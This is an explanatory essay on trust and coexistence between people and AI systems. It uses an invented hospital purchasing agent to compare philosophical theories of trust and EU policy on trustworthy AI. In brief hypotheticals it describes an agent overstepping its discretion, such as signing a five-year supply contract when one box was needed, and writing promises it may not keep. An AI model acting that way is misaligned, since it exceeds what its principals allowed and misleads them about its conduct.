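# Trust and coexistence between people and AI systems

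## The question and the basic terms

Philosophers, computer scientists and people who work on AI policy ask whether a person can trust an AI system, and on what terms people and such systems might share a society. Governments and companies often call for trust, collaboration or harmony between the two without saying what that would require of anyone. Some technologists propose that shared records and self-executing contracts, of the kind that cryptocurrencies use, could produce trust in how AI systems behave. These questions have become more practical since 2025, when AI companies began to offer systems that spend their users' money.

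### A hospital and its purchasing agent

A hospital might let an AI agent order its supplies. A software firm sells the hospital the agent and runs it, and the agent uses a language model that another company, the developer, trained. The agent monitors the stock of gloves, saline and catheters, and when something runs low it asks suppliers for offers. The suppliers have agents too, so the programs settle the price and delivery date among themselves. The hospital's agent then pays, and a purchasing manager reads a summary on Friday.

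The case is invented, but most of its parts exist, and its hospital is probably not far ahead of real ones. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Health systems scale AI agents*, reported that an agent at Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months, and that agents in its call centre cancel and reschedule appointments. Hospital executives told the same publication that they were holding back on using agents for clinical work. Purchasing is administrative work, but mistakes in it can still affect patients, for example if the wrong catheter is ordered and used. The consultancy Gartner (2026) advises hospitals to prepare for supply rooms in which cameras track the stock and AI starts the reordering, but this is a forecast, and Gartner names no hospital that already works this way. Genesis Automation Healthcare (2026), in *Following Its AHRMM26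 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program*, described a more modest product that gives hospital supply staff recommendations and alerts but leaves every decision to them. Outside hospitals, Fortune (2026) reported Mastercard's plans for agents that procure services for businesses, such as one that a coffee shop authorises to buy advertising for a launch.

Merely to use the agent, the hospital would need roughly what it needs to use a payroll program: a trial period with a known error rate, a cap on spending, enough spare stock to cover a failed order, somebody who can switch the agent off, and a contract that settles who pays for mistakes. It would not need a view about what the agent, or anyone behind it, is trying to achieve.

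Trust also requires the hospital to leave itself exposed, for example by running down the spare stock and dropping the Friday summary, and to expect good treatment in situations that no rule covers. Suppose saline runs short nationally and a supplier's agent offers a substitute that meets the written specification but that the nurses find hard to use. A purchasing officer whom the hospital trusts would call the ward first. To trust the agent, the hospital would have to expect similar care from it and be able to regard a failure as a betrayal, not only as a disappointment. This possibility of betrayal is the usual distinction between trust and mere reliance.

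A program may not be able to betray anyone. If the agent buys the wrong catheters because it misread a code, the purchasing manager will be annoyed. If she learns that it bought them because the software firm takes a commission from the manufacturer, she will rightly feel wronged, but by the firm rather than the program. Whether the hospital can be betrayed therefore depends largely on who or what it is trusting.

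### From tools to partners

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of the idea that people and computers could be partners. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote it when a programmer might need a day to prepare a problem for the machine. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living closely together. For example, the fig tree is pollinated by one species of insect, whose larva feeds inside the tree's ovary. The tree and the insect thrive together, and neither can live without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become coupled about as tightly.

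Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed, the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In a system that engineers tried and failed to automate fully, the remaining people help the machine by doing what it could not. In symbiosis, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results, and step in when something very improbable happened. The computer would do the routine work between decisions. Licklider thought that this work made up a large share of the total, though he admitted that his evidence was slight. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think.

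Licklider did not expect symbiosis between people and computers to be permanent. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he expected symbiosis to fill the "fairly long interim" before that. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also qualified the rule that people would set the goals, saying it would hold "at least in the early years".

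Licklider describes the computer as a partner whose contributions a person evaluates before building on them, so she has little need to trust it. The hospital's agent works without that check.

Trust became a policy slogan with the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that the European Commission and other bodies issued from about 2019. Systems that spend money for ordinary users came later. In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that American users could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and described this as a first step toward commerce by AI agents. Quartz (2026) reported that few merchants signed up, partly because OpenAI took 4% of each sale, and that the company dropped the feature in March 2026. OpenAI tried again in November 2026 with a wallet that agents can pay from.

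The subtitle of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) is about building "trusted agentic payments", but the product requires a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, from The Paypers, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will later set limits on amount, category or period and let the agent buy within them. For now the user supervises each purchase, so "trusted" describes how OpenAI hopes the agent will be used.

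Most shoppers seem to share the caution. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by Okta, a company that sells identity-checking software, in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it and 67% said they were unlikely to. Among early adopters, 62% would allow it. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people will do once a service is cheap and familiar, but behavior so far also suggests caution. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that agents placed only about 500 of some 320 million Uber rides and orders in the last week of October 2026. It also reported that daily spending through one agent wallet, run by the payments company Stripe, grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. Stripe did not disclose the sums, so the growth may reflect a small starting amount more than a large current one.

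### Agents, coexistence and ledgers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as purchases or messages, with little step-by-step direction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. Neither definition implies that the system has motives or a conscience. Vendors use "agent" more loosely. The Genesis product, for example, is called an agent although it takes no action of its own. The hospital's purchasing program is an agent in the full sense because it commits the hospital's money.

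Human-AI coexistence means a lasting arrangement in which people and AI systems that act with some independence share a society. It requires less than partnership or harmony. Neighbours who never speak coexist, and so do firms that keep each other's machines out. Amazon has blocked the shopping agent of Meta, the owner of Facebook, from its retail site, while Digiday reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Both policies set terms of coexistence, but Walmart's allows agents to do more.

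The remaining terms come from the technology behind cryptocurrencies. A ledger is a record that parties can add to but none can secretly change, because many of them hold copies and an altered copy no longer matches the rest. A blockchain is one kind of ledger, which first appeared in 2008 with the digital currency Bitcoin. If the hospital and its suppliers kept their orders on a ledger and one supplier changed last March's price in its own copy, the mismatch with the other copies would reveal the change.

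A smart contract is a program on a ledger that automatically carries out an agreement when set conditions are met. The hospital could lock the payment for a thousand boxes of gloves in a smart contract, which would release the money when the delivery was recorded. The supplier would then not have to chase an invoice or worry that the hospital would withhold payment. But someone would still have to report that the gloves had arrived. Becker and Bodó (2021) point out in *Trust in blockchain-based systems* that smart contracts in real use always need a trusted outside party of this kind, such as an "oracle", which supplies the program with facts from outside the ledger.

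In this setting, a token is a unit that a ledger records as belonging to somebody, who can usually transfer it. It may represent money, a vote or a claim on something. The payment token in OpenAI's wallet is instead a substitute for the customer's card details, with its own number and expiry date. Language model engineers also use the word for the fragments of text that a model processes.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

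One question is what trust, collaboration and harmony mean when one of the parties is an AI system, and whether they are sensible things to design for. The other is whether ledgers, public registries and smart contracts can produce trust in how AI systems behave.

People who think they disagree about the second question are often disagreeing about the first. Suppose the hospital had a complete and unalterable record of everything its agent bought, and a smart contract that made overspending impossible. Someone who defines trust as a well-founded expectation of good performance would say that this infrastructure had produced trust, while someone who defines it as a willingness to depend on another without a guarantee would say that the infrastructure had removed the need for it. The second view has serious support. Gabriel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, suggest that the more evidence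 a person has that things will turn out as expected, the less they need to trust.

Becker and Bodó found the same division in the academic literature on blockchains. Some authors call the technology "trust-free" because strangers can deal with each other through it without trusting one another. Others reply that the trust has only moved to the people who write the software, those who run the network, or new middlemen such as currency exchanges. Becker and Bodó complain that many works in this literature never define trust precisely. Without a clear definition, it is hard to see how a dispute over whether a machine increases or reduces trust could end.

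Definitions will not settle every question, though. For example, engineering determines whether a ledger can hold the facts about an AI system that a hospital would care about.

### What the hospital might be trusting

"The hospital trusts the agent" can mean at least four things, since the hospital may be depending on the model, the developer that trained it, the firm that deploys it, or the institutions around them all. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish the assistant from its developer. They add that users can only trust a developer as an organisation, because responsibility in a large company is spread over many people whose motives an outsider cannot make out. For the hospital, we also need to distinguish the deploying firm and the institutions.

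The model may be good or bad at the job. It can misread a size code or fall for a fraud. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, relays a Wall Street Journal report in which payment executives describe agents that bought from fake shops and never received the goods. The hospital can learn something about the model's competence from a trial period, but much less about the developer, which can update the model afterwards. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people who know an older version may misjudge what a newer one can do, and that users can seldom find out what a system has been optimised for or how the developer tested it.

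The deploying firm writes the agent's instructions and chooses the approved suppliers, so a commission from a glove manufacturer would influence purchases through those instructions or that list, and the model itself could be faultless. Gabriel and colleagues give a consumer example in which a user believes that an assistant books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The developer is at fault in their example, but when a separate firm deploys the system, either the developer or that firm could be at fault, and the hospital may have no way to tell which.

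Institutions are also involved, including the bank that handles the payment, courts, regulators and insurers. Becker and Bodó count laws, contracts, oversight bodies and insurance among the assurances that let one party depend on another it knows little about. For agents, these assurances are still developing and differ between institutions. Arvinte reports that JPMorgan Chase has blocked agents that try to pay with card details customers gave them. Wells Fargo allows agents, but Inc. Russia reports that its terms make customers responsible from 24 November 2026 for what the agents they authorise do. Under such terms, a hospital would bear losses from its agent's mistakes that another bank might have absorbed.

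People often trust one of these parties because they trust another. A hospital that cannot judge a model may accept it because it knows the developer, or because an outside body has tested it. Gabriel and colleagues allow that people can trust an AI system in this derived sense. Such trust fails when one party is trustworthy and another is not, as when a reputable developer's model runs under a disreputable firm's instructions.

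The suppliers' agents double the list, because each has its own model, developer and deploying firm, none of which the hospital chose. The hospital may share a legal system and perhaps a bank with a supplier, and know nothing else about the model or companies behind the agent quoting it a price for saline.

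## Trust, reliance and confidence

Most philosophers who write about trust agree that it is reliance plus something else. They disagree about what else it requires, and whether anyone can trust an AI system depends largely on the answer. Of five influential accounts, three rule out trusting the hospital's purchasing agent, one allows it, and one could be read either way.

### Goodwill and being counted on

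The modern discussion begins with the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She noticed that moral philosophers wrote a lot about cooperation and contracts but hardly anything about trust, although people trust others all day long, such as when they ask strangers for directions or fall asleep on trains. To separate trust from reliance, she used a story about Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours in Königsberg supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not walk for their sake and they were relying only on his habits. Baier proposed that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill towards oneself.

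Anyone who depends on another person's goodwill is vulnerable to its limits. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as accepting that another person could bear ill will or be indifferent, without expecting either. She also thought that trust gives the other person discretion, because people need help looking after the things they value, and a helper has to judge how to do it. So when A trusts B with a valued thing C, B can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Her example of doing too much is a babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple.

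The purchasing agent has this kind of discretion. The hospital puts it in charge of the saline budget and expects it to do more than follow rules, so it could overstep as the babysitter did, for instance by signing a five-year supply contract when the hospital needed one box. But a program has no goodwill in any ordinary sense, so on Baier's account the hospital relies on the agent without trusting it. The hospital probably both relies on and trusts the firm that runs the agent, much as customers do with a shopkeeper in Baier's example. They can rely on his concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this costs him nothing.

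The hospital also trusts the firm to do something specific. *The Metaphysics of Trust* starts from behaviour in which A, by doing one thing, trusts B to do another. The hospital, by running down its spare saline, trusts the firm to fix a failed order overnight, but it may not trust the firm with anything else.

Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out that a con artist may rely on his victim's kindness without trusting her. *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis (Kearns, 2022), describes a fraudster who pretends to help someone back into her bank account and relies on her goodwill to get the password. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, Zac Cogley addresses this problem by requiring the truster to believe that the other person *owes* them goodwill, which the fraudster does not believe. The entry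 also records the objection that trust does not require relying on goodwill at all, since people trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well.

Karen Jones revised the theory in 1996 to address a different problem, which was why people sometimes object to being trusted. They object to being counted on, since they would hardly object to someone's good opinion of them. Jones therefore defined trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in some domain, together with a confident expectation that the thought of being counted on will move that person directly and favourably. A con artist with a sob story arguably meets even this condition, since he expects that thought to move his victim.

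A language-model agent comes unusually close, for a machine, to the behaviour Jones describes. If the purchasing manager tells it that the ward has no spare saline and is depending on tonight's order, it may well pay more for faster delivery. On Jones's 1996 account, this is still not trustworthiness, because the response must come from goodwill. She later dropped that condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had come to think that "goodwill" meant either friendly feeling, which is too narrow, or a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive. In her later theory, trustworthy people treat the fact that somebody is counting on them as a compelling reason to act, whether out of love, duty or conscientiousness. People who are indifferent still don't qualify, and it is natural to suspect a program of being indifferent.

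### Interests, commitments and probabilities

Russell Hardin based trust on interest rather than goodwill. On his account, one person trusts another when she can reasonably expect him to take her interests into account because they are hers. The trusted person normally does so because he wants the relationship to continue, and Hardin says that he has then "encapsulated" her interests in his own. This account fits commerce well. The hospital can trust a glove supplier that wants next year's contract without believing that the supplier feels goodwill toward it.

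The account is weakest where one party can hide something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them nearby for his sexual daydreams. He serves their interests well enough to keep them, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Similarly, a software firm that takes a secret commission and wants its contract renewed has a reason to deliver on time but not to disclose the commission.

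Hardin wrote in 2002 that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to find out his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily (quoted in Hatherley, 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*). His description fits the purchasing agent fairly well.

Katherine Hawley argued that to trust somebody to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. On her account, commitments can be implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial, welcome or unwelcome, and a role can confer them. If her partner comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night but she has never committed to doing so, he has no ground for feeling betrayed when she does not cook. A person's motive for keeping a commitment does not matter, so a surly supplier who delivers only to avoid a penalty can be trustworthy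 about deliveries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Andrew Kirton's counterexample of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. If his feeling was apt, people can trust others to act against a commitment. This kind of trust is also useful to hospitals, which want a buyer who will sometimes refuse a product that meets the written specification.

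On Hawley's account, the purchasing agent's lack of motives would not rule out trusting it, but it is unclear whether a program can have the commitment that trust requires.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust adds only a probability to reliance. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) quotes him as defining trust as the subjective probability that one agent assigns to another's performing a particular action, whether or not the first can monitor it, when the first agent's own action depends on it. Suppose a correct order saves the hospital £20 in staff time and a wrong one costs £980. The hospital then gains on average by using the agent if the chance of a correct order is above 98 per cent, the point at which the expected saving equals the expected loss (0.98 × £20 = 0.02 × £980). On Gambetta's definition, the hospital's trust in the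 agent is its own estimate of that chance, and no further judgement about the agent's goodwill is needed.

Jones calls theories of this kind "risk-assessment" views, and critics object that they erase the distinction between trust and reliance instead of explaining it. Hatherley describes a thief who has watched a wealthy homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and who plans his burglary for the following Monday. The thief thinks it very likely that she will leave, has no control over whether she does, and acts on that expectation, but few people would say that he trusts her.

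### Four hard cases

The accounts come apart most clearly where one party depends on another without any ordinary bond between them.

| What trust adds to reliance | Kant's neighbours | Con artist and victim | People crossing a bridge | Hospital and its agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Reliance | Trust, which seems wrong | Reliance | Reliance |
| Goodwill, moved by being counted on | Reliance | Trust, if he tells a sob story | Reliance | Reliance |
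| Encapsulated interest | Reliance | Usually reliance | Reliance | Reliance |
| Commitment | Reliance | Reliance, unless she has promised | Reliance | Depends on whether a program can have commitments |
| Subjective probability | Trust | Trust | Reliance, as a bridge is not an agent | Trust |

A bridge cannot betray anybody, but if it falls because an inspector signed the form without leaving his car, he has betrayed the people who crossed it, even though he and they had never heard of each other. Baier allows for this because she thinks people can be trusted without knowing it. In Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit's theory, however, the truster must make the reliance plain to the other person, because it is supposed to give him a reason to prove reliable. An inspector knows in a general way that people will drive over the bridge, which may or may not be enough to meet this requirement.

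Gambetta's definition excludes the bridge only because it mentions "another agent". The same arithmetic would work for a steel cable with a known failure rate. The purchasing agent acts, so it easily fits the definition. But the definition treats the agent so much like a cable that it is little help in judging whether anyone could betray the hospital.

### The category-error argument

Hatherley concludes that people who speak of trusting an AI system have misunderstood what trust is. Others have called this a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, as Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, recount. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

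1. To trust is to rely on somebody and also either to credit them with a suitable motive or to hold them answerable for what they do.
2. AI systems have no motives.
3. AI systems cannot answer for what they do.
4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Hatherley thinks this matters in medicine because, if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors ought to defer to it. Patients would then depend on something that cannot receive their trust, and their relationships with their doctors would become shallower. He accepts that ordinary tools do no such harm, since a patient whose doctor uses a stethoscope still trusts the doctor's judgement of what she hears. He worries about doctors whose own judgement no longer adds anything. But even such a doctor has decided to defer, and the patient can ask her to justify that decision, so the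 loss may be smaller than he fears.

**Does trust need a motive or answerability?** Gambetta says it doesn't, but his view implies that the thief trusts the homeowner. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen agrees that it doesn't, but more promisingly looks for what trust adds to reliance in the person who trusts. For Nguyen, to trust something is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it. Kearns, who builds on his work, argues that people need this attitude because nobody has time to learn how a carburettor works or how a dentist reads X-rays, and a person who insisted on checking could hardly do anything. For Kearns, A trusts B to do X in a context when A treats B's doing X as a means to one of A's ends and, in that context, does not question it. Kearns illustrates the role of context with a friend who had a new licence, borrowed Kearns's car and nearly crashed after driving the wrong way down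 a one-way street in San Francisco. The friend may now drive alone in the suburbs but only with company in the city.

By this standard, a hospital that has stopped reading the Friday summary for gloves but still reads it for catheters trusts its agent about gloves. That seems a natural way to speak, and it identifies a real danger of automation, that nobody is checking. But people cross most bridges without question, and Kant's neighbours presumably did not question his walk, yet a collapsed bridge or a missed walk would not have betrayed them. An unquestioning attitude therefore does not explain why some failures are betrayals. Some philosophers respond to the long dispute over trust by accepting that it has several forms, which seems right here. Nguyen describes the hospital's state of mind when it stops checking, and Baier describes what makes it reasonable to feel wronged afterwards.

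Mark Coeckelbergh starts from how people experience trust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) cites him for the view that trust is less a calculation than a feeling or attitude that comes before reflection and makes life in a community possible. Friends do not estimate each other's reliability, and they may notice their trust only when something goes wrong. Baier would have agreed in part. In *Trust*, a later lecture, she described trust as at once a belief, a feeling and a disposition of the will, and said that people notice the feeling most when it has gone, as when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. If trust is partly a way of experiencing others, there is some reason to say that people trust a chatbot when they confide in it and feel hurt when it misleads them.

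Holton says that to trust is to rely on someone while taking a "participant stance" towards them, which means treating them as a person responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed. People can take that stance towards a machine, just as they can trust a con artist. The category-error argument therefore cannot show that people *do not* trust AI systems. At most it shows that such trust is never fitting. Jones and others raise a related objection to Holton's theory, that readiness to feel betrayed does not explain when betrayal is the right thing to feel.

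Hatherley says that AI systems lack motivation entirely, and he compares trusting one to trusting the sun to rise. The comparison does not suit a purchasing agent, which, unlike the sun, adjusts to what people need. It compares offers, tries another supplier if the first is out of stock, and changes its plan when the ward's needs change. Hardin's automaton did something similar, but he still refused to trust it, presumably because it did not serve his interests because they were his. The purchasing agent serves the hospital's interests because a software firm set it up to do so.

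But a human buyer may serve the hospital's interests because it pays him. Margaret Urban Walker develops Holton's idea into a theory of what people may rightly expect of each other. She allows that a trustworthy person can act from pride in a role or fear of penalties. Hawley does not require any motive. So even if the agent has no motives, this rules out trust only on accounts that require them, such as Baier's and Hardin's. The category-error argument must rely on the premise about answerability to persuade Walker or Hawley.

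**Can an AI system answer for what it does?** Hatherley argues that trusting a clinician places an obligation on the clinician, who can be blamed for failing to meet it. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, blaming the system would be misguided, and people would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible instead. This is the strongest part of the argument. The purchasing agent has no salary to lose, and so far as anyone knows, a reprimand would mean nothing to it.

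If designers and hospitals deserve blame for a failure, people can also trust them to prevent it. Kearns illustrates Walker's idea of "default trust" with an airline that sells a passenger a ticket, lets her reach the gate and then turns her away because it has sold the seat twice. She feels more than disappointment, though she has never met the ticketing agents or software engineers responsible. In Walker's view, she trusts the organisation as a whole, whose job is to train and equip whoever fills its roles. A hospital can trust the firm behind its agent in the same way. Hatherley does not deny this, since his conclusion concerns only the agent itself and he deliberately leaves aside trust in groups and institutions.

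Trust in makers needs its own grounds, however, and a good record of purchases supplies only some of them. Baltes and colleagues cite Arianna Manzini and others, who say that users of AI assistants would need, among other things, evidence about how the assistant functions, the practices of the organisation that develops it, and oversight by outside bodies.

The agent itself might instead have obligations. Hawley says that roles can confer commitments, and artefacts have roles of a sort. The agent exists to buy suitable supplies at a fair price, so perhaps it is trustworthy when it meets the obligations that come with that function, just as a pump is good when it does what pumps are for. An agent could then be trustworthy without having a mind. But it is hard to say which function counts. If the software firm configured the agent partly to collect commissions, an agent that overpays for gloves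 is fulfilling its function as the firm sees it, but not as the hospital does.

An example from Paaßen and colleagues shows why the choice of function matters. They imagine a health insurer that sets premiums with a system for estimating a person's risk of future illness, which independent agencies have certified. A customer could still have good reason to distrust the system, because the insurer makes money from overestimates, even if the estimates are never too high. The certificate covers how well the system performs its function, but the customer wants to know whose purposes that function serves, which is again a question about people and institutions.

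### Agents that make promises

Language models complicate the argument because they use the words people use to take on obligations. Paaßen and colleagues observe that people speak to their cars and communicate with their pets, but that conversational AI speaks people's own language, which blurs the practical difference between how people treat artefacts and how they treat each other. The hospital's agent might write that it values patient safety above price and promise to ask the ward before accepting any substitute for saline.

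On Gambetta's definition, the promise matters as evidence of what the agent will do. If tests show that the agent nearly always consults the ward after writing such a sentence, the hospital should raise its estimate of the probability that the agent will consult the ward. The sentence is not evidence if the agent writes it whether or not it goes on to consult anyone. The hospital can test this without settling what the agent means by the sentence.

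The promise matters more on Hawley's account, because a promise is the standard way to acquire a commitment and the motive for keeping it is irrelevant. An agent that promises and performs may still not be trustworthy in her sense, because a commitment is something that other people can hold one to. A purchasing officer who broke her word to the ward would have to explain herself to the nurses. An agent may start its next session with no record of the promise, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Engineers could give the agent a lasting memory, or write the promised check into the surrounding software so that no order for a substitute could go through without the ward's approval. The hospital would then have better grounds for relying on the check, but it would still have no one to reproach except the people who built the system.

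For now, the most sensible reading is that the firm makes the promise through its agent. The firm is bound to the hospital if the contract obliges it to stand behind what the agent writes, but no one is bound if the contract disclaims the agent's statements. This does not show that artificial systems could never make commitments of their own. That possibility would be harder to rule out for a system with a lasting identity and something to lose that mattered to it. But a system's ability to write fluent promises is not a sign that it has either, since a model can learn to write them both from people who keep their promises and from people who do not.

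### Confidence

Sociologists also distinguish trust from confidence, based less on what the other party is like than on how the person who depends on them sees the situation. Niklas Luhmann held that trust involves a choice between alternatives. Anthony Giddens, in a passage that De Filippi and colleagues quote, explains this with the example of buying a used car. A buyer who could have bought a new car knows she may be getting a dud, and she trusts the salesperson or the firm's reputation. Someone who never considers the alternatives has confidence rather than trust. When things go wrong, a person who trusted partly blames herself for choosing badly, while a person who was confident blames others or bad luck.

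De Filippi and colleagues contrast trust with confidence in four respects, one of which is the mental state involved. They describe trust as a decision made under uncertainty or complexity, and confidence as an assurance that grows out of experience or evidence. One can decide to trust but not to be confident. For example, an airline passenger does not usually consider whether the wings will hold, because she knows that few planes crash.

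They trace trust to the integrity of a personal relationship or to a leap of faith, and confidence to predictable, regulated processes or to larger systems in the background. Such confidence can survive a breach of trust. They cite Watergate, after which Americans lost trust in President Nixon but, judging by turnout in the elections that followed, kept their confidence in democracy.

Trust and confidence also differ in what they can be directed at. People can have confidence in a person, a company or the economy, but they can trust only a party they could write a letter to. That rules out the economy, which has no intentions and cannot acknowledge that somebody is depending on it. A language-model agent is hard to classify by this test. The purchasing manager can write to it and get a polite reply within seconds, but the test was meant to pick out parties with motives of their own who can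 return or refuse trust, and a quick reply does not establish that the agent is one.

The remaining difference between trust and confidence is vulnerability. People who trust are exposed to the other party's freedom to act against them, while people who are confident do not feel exposed because they do not think of the system as having a choice. They may be exposed all the same, as when a hospital is wholly confident in a purchasing system that a dishonest firm has rigged against it.

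The two attitudes also support each other. The passenger's confidence in the plane rests partly on trust in the engineers who tested it and the regulators who oversee them. Confidence in the licensing system makes it easier for a patient to trust an unfamiliar doctor. De Filippi and colleagues use the distinction to argue that blockchains produce confidence in a procedure, but users must still trust the people who maintain the network.

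For most software, confidence is the right goal. The hospital has confidence in its payroll program, which applies the same rules each month. De Filippi and colleagues have such software in mind when they write that a person who can correctly predict how a technology will operate no longer needs to trust it. A purchasing agent built on a language model is less predictable because it does not follow a fixed list of steps. A thousand correct orders for gloves justify confidence about the next ordinary order for gloves, but they are much weaker evidence about what the agent will do in a national shortage, when a supplier's agent offers it something it has never bought before. The hospital can require a person's approval for such purchases, or it can leave them to the agent and trust the people who built and run it.

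## Trust as an aim of law and policy

A government can try to increase people's trust in AI systems or make the systems more trustworthy, and it can achieve either without the other. Suppose it wants hospitals to trust purchasing agents. It could publish success stories and hand out labels, so that managers feel easier about dropping the Friday summary. It could also make firms disclose their commissions and test their products, which would reduce the harm to managers who drop it. Policy documents often use the same few words for both aims.

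### More trust or better-placed trust

In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called increasing trust "a stupid aim". She gave the example of the investors who trusted Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose fund was a fraud, with their savings. O'Neill wants more trust in people who deserve it and less in people who don't, which means judging whether a particular person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She also has competent, honest friends whom she would not ask to post a letter, because they forget.

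A software firm can also be competent and reliable but dishonest. It may take a secret commission on a hospital's catheters and still deliver the right ones on time. A campaign that raised the hospital's trust in such products would help the firm keep overcharging. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College, O'Neill remarked that misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people "in the business of duping others".

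Too little trust also causes problems. A hospital that checks every order from a reliable agent wastes a clerk's morning, so a government might reasonably want to raise trust in products that deserve more of it. O'Neill's argument allows for that, but she points out that trust is given by other people, and anyone who wants it can only supply a basis for it, by being trustworthy and providing evidence that those people can use. The shop where she buys her socks takes them back without asking questions, and she trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. A software firm could similarly refund any order that a ward rejects. That would be good evidence that the firm expects few rejections, but poor evidence about whether commissions influence the orders, since a ward is unlikely to reject a catheter that fits just because it is overpriced.

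Demanding more evidence that people do their work well may also make them less worthy of trust, if producing the evidence keeps them from the work. O'Neill recalls a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. No amount of paperwork makes trust unnecessary, either. In excerpts from her Reith Lectures on the University of Cambridge's website, O'Neill says that people need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

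### What the texts ask for

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements: human control, technical robustness and safety, privacy and good data management, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for the system and its results. The guidelines end with an assessment list, mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary.

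"Trustworthy" here names a property, but the seven requirements do not all describe the same thing. The hospital could test the agent's technical robustness by feeding it misprinted size codes, but testing the program could not establish accountability, which depends on whether somebody at the software firm has to answer for a bad order. Freiman (2022) reports in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that the ethicist Mark Ryan reads the group as allowing for trust in the technology, in the people and organisations behind it, and in the whole arrangement of people and machines. The group also had public attitudes in mind and called trust the "bedrock of societies", as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*.

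The Commission's next major document, a 2020 White Paper, treated trust mainly as a means to wider adoption of AI. Laux and colleagues quote its statement that lack of trust is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission therefore planned an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to use the technology. Trust in this sense is a public attitude, and by the Commission's reasoning, public trust in bad systems would also have removed the obstacle to adoption.

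The Commission was not unusual in this. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) examined roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies, and found that most of those that discuss trust treat it as a precondition for something else. In Australia's framework, for instance, citizens need to trust AI applications so that the country can enjoy the benefits. The paper also found that the guidelines describe trust as something to build, foster, gain, promote and reinforce, and only rarely as something people might lose. Only a few warn against trusting too much.

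The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is worded more carefully. Its second stated purpose, after improving the EU's internal market, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to the European Commission's text of *Article 1*. The same sentence commits the EU to a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. "Trustworthy" again describes a property, this time of the AI whose adoption the law should promote. The phrase does not require the public to trust AI, and *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust, either between people or in institutions.

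The phrase has two possible readings, though. Lawmakers may want people to use trustworthy systems instead of untrustworthy ones, an aim that O'Neill could share. Or they may want people to use more AI, and expect the law to make it trustworthy. If most systems on sale turned out to be untrustworthy, a law that kept adoption low would succeed on the first reading and fail on the second.

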